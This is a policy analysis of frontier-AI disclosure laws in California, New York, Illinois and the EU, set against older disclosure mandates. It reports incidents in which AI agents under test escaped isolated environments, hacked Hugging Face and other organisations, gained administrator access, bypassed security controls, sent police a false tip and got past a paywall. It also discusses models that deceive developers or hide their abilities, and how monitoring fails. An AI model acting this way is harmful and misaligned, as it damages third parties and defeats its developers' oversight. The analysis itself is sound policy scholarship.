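New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, which might allow a developer to investigate first.

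New York also gives its officials more power over disclosure. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-risk summaries, and it can make rules that require more reporting. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contact details every two years and help pay for the office. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Fines for breaking the Act's main duties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

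The New York Act has no whistleblower section and no audit requirement. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says that developers must audit their safety protocols, but it describes the Act as it stood before the amendment.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, does require audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, protects whistleblowers and has the same maximum fines as New York's.

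Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may know less than the auditor.

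The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. In the earlier example, the developer that promised only to consider outside testing could still pass every audit.

### The European Union

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together come close to the EU's AI Act. The Act covers similar subjects but also imposes safety duties directly. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. A company can't escape the duty to reduce risk by writing a framework that commits it to little. The Act presumes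 that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries of them only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

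Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
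| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public from 2028 | To the AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the code expects outside evaluation in many cases |
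| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's additions in 2026

California passed two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The second law, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

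Newsom ordered faster action on 18 September, after revelations that AI agents had defeated developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verification criteria and 1 December 2027 for the work on auditors. It also asked officials to study four changes to the law:

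- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories;
- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent losses of control.

The last item suggests that the state doubted whether SB 53 covered the incidents that had prompted the order.

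The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would, under the recommendations, set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

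These proposals came within fourteen months of SB 53's passage, which is some evidence against the fear that the law would make legislators consider the problem solved. But they still need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

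### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could override SB 53, but attempts to pass one have struggled. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision limiting state AI laws. The Cato Institute quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn's argument that Congress couldn't block states from protecting children until it had passed its own protections. President Trump has also tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, but according to JD Supra's analysis, the order doesn't override them without further action by federal agencies or the courts.

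On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would apply a similar framework nationally, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

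OpenAI's plan would keep the existing duties but could block stricter ones, including the shutdown power and the cap that California's officials now recommend. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or to treat it as a minimum that states can add to.

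## What AI developers have disclosed so far

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The biggest disclosure of the year was that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems in July. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### Why developers keep two documents

A company's published framework is weak evidence of the law's effect, because most large developers already had one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

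SB 53 allows fines against developers that break such a promise, and two of these companies responded by writing a second document. According to Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Google had no separate compliance document at that point. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their older policies as voluntary ones.

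A developer with a voluntary document alongside its legally binding one can promise more than the law requires without risking a fine whenever it falls short. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework still goes beyond its legal duties. But Nolan warns that a company can also put its ambitious language in the document it may change at will and only the legal minimum in the binding one.

OpenAI's compliance framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice names the same four, but the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 does not include manipulation. The European code therefore probably shaped OpenAI's framework at least as much as SB 53 did.

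Companies can freely change voluntary policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or delay releases if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while less careful competitors carried on, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. This replaced a limit on its conduct with a promise to disclose, a substitution that Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn legislators against. Critics still faulted Anthropic for the change in November, when The Next Web reported on a statement calling it "not a safe AI company".

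California had no grounds to object when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because the commitment was in the company's voluntary policy. If it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it under SB 53's 30-day rule. The company would have had to explain the change publicly, which it did anyway. Nolan's argument that a company can't edit a compliance framework without legal exposure therefore overstates the difference between the two documents. Putting a promise in the compliance framework matters mainly while the promise is in force, because the state can fine a developer that breaks it before withdrawing it.

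### How specific the frameworks are

The most detailed scoring of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), dates from just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

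Nearly all the frameworks had the same gaps. Companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, did not name the capabilities at which they would stop development, and had no systematic way of looking for risks nobody had thought of. The first gap may partly reflect a lack of data. An aircraft maker can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. Naming a stopping point is easier, so missing data is a weaker explanation for the second gap.

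A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index that Bommasani and colleagues used in their California report, fell in the same period. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall came from harder questions and newly added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Still, developers were not becoming steadily more open on their own, which is an argument for requiring disclosure.

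Repeating both studies with the same criteria would show whether SB 53 improved the documents, though a higher score would not prove that any developer had become more careful.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone do significant harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

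OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with that rating, including protection against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that they were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

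An outsider would have to know what the framework meant and how autonomous the model was to decide who was right. OpenAI had the best evidence on both because it had written the framework and run the tests. A developer that faces fines for breaking its framework also has a reason to keep the wording vague. An independent auditor, which Illinois will require from 2028, would at least have to take a position on whether the company had complied.

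There is no public sign that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, acted on the complaint. He may have judged OpenAI's reading reasonable, or lacked the staff to test it. OpenAI released the model, and the dispute had no visible effect on its sale.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of "an even more capable" unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). The tests were supposed to take place in an isolated environment, but the agents got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

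The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The company had made the incident public by 22 July.

The complaint goes further than OpenAI's own account. It alleges that the company:

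- removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under constant oversight;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were using outsiders' resources;
- failed to follow its own internal policies;
- lost control of agents that then gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

No court has ruled on these allegations. But OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from the victim is damaging, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. New York's 72-hour reporting period and California's 15-day period would both have started late.

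More cases came to light in the autumn. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. The company notified organisations if its models had bypassed their security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services.

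Anthropic had incidents too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits, cites news reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that its model Claude once got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained access to an Australian government health database. Anthropic's two cases look less serious than a two-day attack by hundreds of agents, though the false murder tip could have put an innocent person under suspicion.

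It is hard to say how common such incidents are. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The nonprofits refer to reports that several companies were investigating thousands of events. These figures measure different things, since one escape can affect several organisations and another may never leave the company's own network. Without a common definition, the public can't tell whether OpenAI had more incidents than its rivals or looked harder for them. A company that searches thoroughly and reports what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search.

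### Why SB 53 did not cover the first hack

California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because the hack injured nobody, it could have qualified only under the law's narrow provision on deceptive models. OpenAI could therefore have kept the hack from the state without breaking the reporting rule.

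Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. An incident could be a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, even if nobody was hurt, but it had to have demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The hack would probably have qualified, although OpenAI could have argued that breaking into a platform for sharing models was far from a harm on that scale.

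European law came closer to covering the hack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to such tests at all, because it exempts research. This uncertainty matters most for unreleased models like the one OpenAI was testing.

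Since then, California officials have studied a wider definition of an incident as part of Newsom's September order. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report favour SB 53's general approach and also want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

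### What the authorities did

A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI over the summer, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the start of October and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

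The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. California's main case over the hacks therefore relies on general laws that long predate frontier AI.

The choice of law affects the possible penalties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500, so 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI at most $200,000 if the court counted each one once. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers, and the total could be far larger if the court counts each misleading statement or each person who received one. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which matters more to a company of its size than either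 sum.

Part of the case against OpenAI compares what the company told the public about its monitoring and secure test environments with what happened. This shows a real benefit of disclosure, because a developer that had said nothing would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

The state also had to subpoena OpenAI for information that its transparency law did not supply. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. But OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for something every major AI lab has found. Barmann (2026),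 in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes him as saying that the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

Bonta sued about six weeks after announcing the October subpoena, which is quick for a complicated investigation, so some of the stonewalling alleged in the complaint may have been ordinary delay. But OpenAI had known about the Hugging Face attack since July.

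The nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One plaintiff, Public Citizen, published Holman's study of the STOCK Act. Only the Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53, so they too sued under the Unfair Competition Law, and they are asking for an injunction rather than money.

Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

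### What the companies asked for

In August, a month after the hack, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its new position is also hard to reconcile with its June plan for a federal law that would stop states from making their own rules.

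The two positions are compatible if OpenAI expects California's law to become the national one. A company that already pays for safeguards also gains when its competitors have to pay for them, as Wiener argued in 2025 when he promised a level playing field. But calling for a stronger law commits OpenAI to little, and its support will mean more if it continues after legislators propose a specific provision, such as the shutdown power that California's officials recommended in November.

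The companies preferred a lighter arrangement in Washington. In the autumn, OpenAI and other developers made a nonbinding agreement with the White House to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated a first version before the companies discussed it with President Trump. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the participants would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, nobody can check whether a company has kept them.

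### Models that only the developer uses

The July tests included a model that OpenAI had not released. Outsiders know least about such models because SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of their risks.

Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from misuse by customers, but no public report on the models would ever become due, and agents running inside the company could still escape, as they did in July. Anthropic made a similar point to Axios, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

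The public would then depend on employees and outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 gives employees limited protection and that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three confirmed that they had been the company's contact with Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that were helping to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules.

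The facts of the dismissals are disputed. Even if the three employees had shared evidence of danger, SB 53 might not have protected them, because it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Other employees now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell evaluators, including those their employer invited.

Anthropic gave one of the bluntest warnings to investors. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, so securities law requires it to describe its risks. According to the nonprofits' complaint, the company warned in its 10 November filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies have a reason to be gloomy in such filings, because shareholders who have been warned will find it harder to sue later, but a company would not make this statement in an advertisement.

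| Disclosure in 2025–2026 | Who received it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks | The public | SB 53, and for OpenAI also the EU code |
| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack | The public | The victim's discovery of the attack |
| Notices to 100 organisations | The organisations affected | OpenAI's own review |
| More than 80 losses of control | The Attorney General, then the public | A state investigation |
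| Anthropic's warning about insurance | Investors and the public | Securities law |

### Signs of a change in conduct

So far SB 53 has clearly changed what companies write. There is much less evidence that it has changed how they test models, and the July hack happened more than six months after the law took effect. According to METR's testimony to Congress, reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions that tell the models how to behave. A company that does only this can still truthfully promise "monitoring" in its framework.

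The hack seems to have had more influence. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Delaying a release would be a real change in conduct, since it would cost the developer revenue. But neither company has said a duty to publish would be the reason, and by November both also had to consider lawsuits, possible European fines and their own staff's doubts.

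## Which findings carry over to AI companies

SB 53 is less than a year old, too young to show whether disclosure will eventually make AI developers more careful. The older mandates give better evidence on why disclosure works or fails. They suggest that a mandate is more likely to change conduct when it meets six conditions:

- Somebody other than the filer makes the underlying record, as inspectors do in mines.
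- The report comes out quickly, in a form its readers can use.
- Some of those readers can impose a cost on the filer.
- The penalty for hiding something is larger than the gain from hiding it.
- The enforcer is independent of the filer.
- The mandate covers the conduct that does the harm.

The evidence for these six conditions is uneven. Several studies measured what happened when a deadline became shorter, but none compared a small penalty with a large one. The mine-safety mandate probably comes closest to meeting all six. The STOCK Act clearly meets only the condition about records.

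### Who makes the record

A broker's record lists the date, price and direction of a trade, and every reader will find the same facts in it. An AI developer's risk assessment depends on the company's own judgment about which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what result counts as dangerous. Two careful teams could test the same model and disagree. When a watchdog group challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute was over whether the model had "long-range autonomy". New York's surgeons had much less discretion than AI developers do, but they could still improve their ratings by turning patients away.

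SB 53's ban on false statements makes up for some of this. To punish a member of Congress for a false report, prosecutors must prove intent. A developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is exempt only if the statement was both honest and reasonable, so the state could win against a developer that was careless. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. But it will be easier to enforce against a company that reports a test it never ran than against one that runs a weak test and finds the result reassuring.

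Incidents are easier to check than risk assessments because the victims often have their own records. For example, Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), officials must review developers' reports and don't have to review the public's. If officials also had to compare victims' reports with developers' reports, California would have something closer to a broker's record.

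### Speed and form

AI rules require faster disclosure than the STOCK Act for models that customers can use. A developer must publish its transparency report by the day it releases the model, while a member of Congress may have until 15 April to report a trade made on 1 March. The rules lose this advantage for incidents, which the public sees only as anonymous annual totals, and for models that a company uses only internally.

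AI companies' risk summaries are harder to compare than congressional trade reports. Researchers can compare thousands of trade reports because they have fixed fields. SB 53 sets no standard for what a risk summary must contain, and a developer can comply by using its system card, the document companies already publish with a new model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that such documents differ so much in detail that they can make some models look safer than others. One company might publish its model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, while another writes only that it found no serious concerns.

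This matters less than it would in Congress, because the large developers publish so few documents that an expert can read them all. She still can't compare the developers' results unless they measure the same things.

### Readers who can impose a cost

AI developers depend more directly on customers and investors than members of Congress do on the people who read their trade reports. A business can cancel a subscription at any time, but a voter has to wait for an election and then weigh a stock trade against everything else the member has done.

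Customers have a weaker reason to punish a careless AI developer than diners have to avoid a dirty restaurant, because switching to a safer developer doesn't protect them from a catastrophe that their old one causes. They would probably care more about an agent that might break into their own systems, so publicity about hacks should create more pressure on developers than publicity about remote disasters.

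Investors are more likely to influence AI companies, because lawsuits and forced delays reduce a company's value. Anthropic's planned share sale will put it under the same kind of pressure that worked on mine owners. OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face hack suggests that a company also responds to the threat of regulation, which in that case came well before any investor could have read an SB 53 report on the hack.

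Pressure can also make reports less honest. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* found that members seeking re-election tended to delay disclosing profitable trades until after the vote, while retiring members, who no longer faced voters, did not. An AI company about to sell shares likewise has more reason both to avoid incidents and to keep quiet about them.

### Comparing the penalties

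The $200 late fee is about 0.7% of the average reported trade of $27,290. A few large trades raise that average, and the fee is about 1.7% of a more typical $12,000 trade. The fee for a first late report is $200 however many trades the report contains, so it is less than 0.1% of the total value of ten average trades reported together.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. For a company with that revenue, the EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $15 million, roughly the same as the Act's fixed alternative of €15 million. Above that revenue, the gap between the two maximum fines grows quickly because only the EU's rises with revenue.

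| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations, $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| California, earlier version of the bill, $10 million | 2% | 0.05% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | 3%, or $15 million | 3%, or $600 million |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the $10 million fine in the third row from SB 53 in response to the bill's opponents. That fine would have mattered to a company just above the threshold but hardly at all to the largest ones.

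These percentages leave out the gain from hiding, which a fine has to outweigh. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to raise its sales by 10%, and a proper safety test would delay the release by a month. Skipping the test would gain the developer about $4.2 million in sales. If regulators discover one skipped test in four, the expected fine is $250,000 in California and $3.75 million under the EU's rules. The expected European fine is nearly as large as the gain, while California's is about a seventeenth of it. For a company forty times as large, the gain and the expected European fine would both grow in proportion, but California's would stay at $250,000.

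The total penalty also depends on the number of violations. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) reproduces the penalty section, which covers making a false statement and failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow one's own framework. A company that hid a reportable incident might commit three of these violations at once and owe up to $3 million. Nobody knows yet how a court would count violations that last for months.

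Publicity may also cost far more than any fine. Mining companies' shares fell by an extra 1.4 percentage points when a danger order appeared in their financial filings. The same fall at an AI company worth $100 billion would be a loss of $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times California's maximum fine. Investors can react that way only if they learn which company had the incident, and they won't learn that from the confidential reports under SB 53.

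None of these ratios includes the harm to other people. California's maximum fine is $1 million, while the same law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage. Victims could sue separately, but a company that can't pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one.

### Who enforces the rules

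AI laws have their clearest advantage over the STOCK Act in who enforces them. Members of Congress judge one another, and the House Ethics Committee dismissed all four late-filing cases that its independent investigators sent it in early 2022. The California Attorney General is independent of OpenAI and sued the company about six weeks after announcing a subpoena. He also has only a few large companies to watch, whereas the ethics committees oversee 535 members and their families' trades.

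Only California's Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, so violations may go unpunished if the office has too few experts or other priorities. New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits. According to Wilson Sonsini, California's law doesn't explicitly rule them out, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their lawyers' fees. Corporate insiders face more enforcers, because shareholders can sue over insiders' short-term trading profits when the company fails to act.

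Even with an independent enforcer, companies can influence the rules themselves, much as Congress weakened its own in 2013. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry groups opposed it or demanded changes. In response, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

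### Conduct outside the rules

The STOCK Act covers members' trades but not the decisions that make the trades profitable. Wei and Zhou concluded that leaders may "shape policy outcomes to enrich themselves", according to Fortune (2025). A trade report doesn't show how a leader scheduled a bill or won a contract for a company.

SB 53 comes closer to regulating the conduct that matters, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An equivalent rule for Congress would require every member to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and would fine members who broke their own.

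The law's coverage of incidents is much weaker because legislators narrowed it. An earlier version of the bill defined some incidents more broadly and might have covered the Hugging Face hack, but amendments limited them to events that cause actual harm. Europe has a similar problem for a different reason. Its rules on serious incidents were written for AI applications and refer to "serious harm to property". Herbosch explains that lawyers appear to understand "property" as physical objects, which would exclude a stolen database. The European Commission has acknowledged the mismatch in its guidelines.

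### Limits of the comparison with Congress

**Private gain and public danger.** A member of Congress who trades on inside information gains at the expense of whoever took the other side of the trade, and has no personal reason to want the trade to fail. An AI developer doesn't profit from an accident, and a serious one could destroy it. Disclosure might therefore work better on developers, because they already want part of what the law is meant to achieve. But they also gain from speed, and a company racing its rivals may see a risk to millions of outsiders as small and accept it.

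A member of Congress can buy a stock without telling anybody, while hundreds of people may know that an AI company skipped a test, so the company's secret is harder to keep and leaves more written evidence. But a company also has lawyers who can write a careful framework and a communications team to explain its failures. The worst punishments for members, such as prison for falsifying a report, have no equivalent for a company under SB 53.

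The STOCK Act treats congressional leaders and new members alike, while the AI laws put the heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue. The AI laws' approach is better as long as companies with more revenue also pose more danger.

Members of Congress make thousands of trades a year, and researchers still struggle to say whether the STOCK Act changed their trading. The effect of a disclosure law on AI catastrophes would be much harder to measure because they are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a disclosure law halves it, ten years without one would be about 90% likely without the law and 95% likely with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore give legislators almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

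Researchers would have to judge an AI transparency law by smaller events, such as agents escaping from test environments. These happen often enough to count, but if the law made companies search harder for them, the count would rise at first and the law would appear to make things worse.

The findings on members' profits therefore have little bearing on AI, but those on how people respond to reporting rules carry over better. A company that can choose its own measure, reporting date or level of detail can protect itself, just as a surgeon can by choosing patients or a member of Congress can by waiting for an election to pass. The company also has more money at stake.

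### Shorter deadlines and standard formats

Shorter deadlines have some of the best evidence behind them, because two-day reporting seems to have ended the backdating of stock gifts. An AI developer has less to gain from misstating the date of an incident, but it could easily delay a report until after a product launch or a share sale.

The main objection to a 72-hour deadline, that early reports will often be wrong, is weak because developers can correct them later and SB 53 already allows amended reports. A more serious problem is that the deadline runs only from when the developer learns of the incident. A shorter deadline would have helped little with the July attack without a duty to monitor agents properly.

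Standard formats for AI companies' disclosures would be cheap, and the evidence from Congress modestly supports them. Stock purchases disclosed in unreadable House filings did better than those in electronic ones, although the difference may reflect who files on paper. The mine-safety results are more encouraging, because investors responded when facts they had overlooked appeared in a document they already used.

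A standard score for AI safety would be risky for the same reason as a surgeon's death rate, because companies could train their models to do well on the published tests and neglect everything else. It would be safer to have companies report facts, such as how long outside testers had access, which version of the model they tested, how many times agents got past a control, and which tests the company skipped. Developers would object that some of these figures reveal trade secrets, such as the computing power used for a model. They could give that information to officials and publish the rest.

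### Independent audits

Audits most directly address the problem that companies write their own safety records. The best evidence comes from mines, but it supports inspection by public officials, and the audits in Illinois will be different.

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Their reports must explain every departure from the law and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company can be fined for skipping the audit, as it can for hiding an incident, but a developer that makes weak promises can still pass the audit.

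Outside investigators may also need financial help from the companies they investigate. The nonprofit METR used about $400,000 of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models, to investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI paid for them, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The payment doesn't show that METR went easy on the company. Enron also had a respected outside auditor before its collapse, which led to the two-day rule for company insiders.

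Large developers have little reason to object to the cost, since $400,000 is 0.08% of $500 million in revenue. A state could charge them a levy and pay the auditors itself, so that no company chose or paid its own. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency divide the costs of running the law among large developers.

California's new audit laws don't go that far. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026), a summary by an advocate of stricter rules, checks by certified verifiers are voluntary and the compulsory register of auditors starts only in 2029. A company that undergoes a check can use it as evidence if someone sues over harm, but the check doesn't settle the case. Cautious companies therefore have a reason to volunteer, while those with the most to hide can decline. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal under which the government would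 license and oversee the verifiers that large developers hire, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

Security is a better objection to audits than cost, because an auditor who can examine unreleased models becomes another target for thieves. Illinois's restrictions on how auditors read sensitive documents are a sensible precaution, but testing a model requires more access than reading about it. The state could reduce the risk by keeping the model on the developer's computers and sending the testers there.

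### Whistleblowers

No outside party records the results of an AI company's risk assessment the way a broker records a stock trade, so an employee who knows that a test went badly may be the only independent source. Lawsuits took decades to reveal what the tobacco companies knew, and an insider with a safe place to report might have revealed it sooner. This argument rests on history, since none of the studies of disclosure measured how much whistleblower protection adds.

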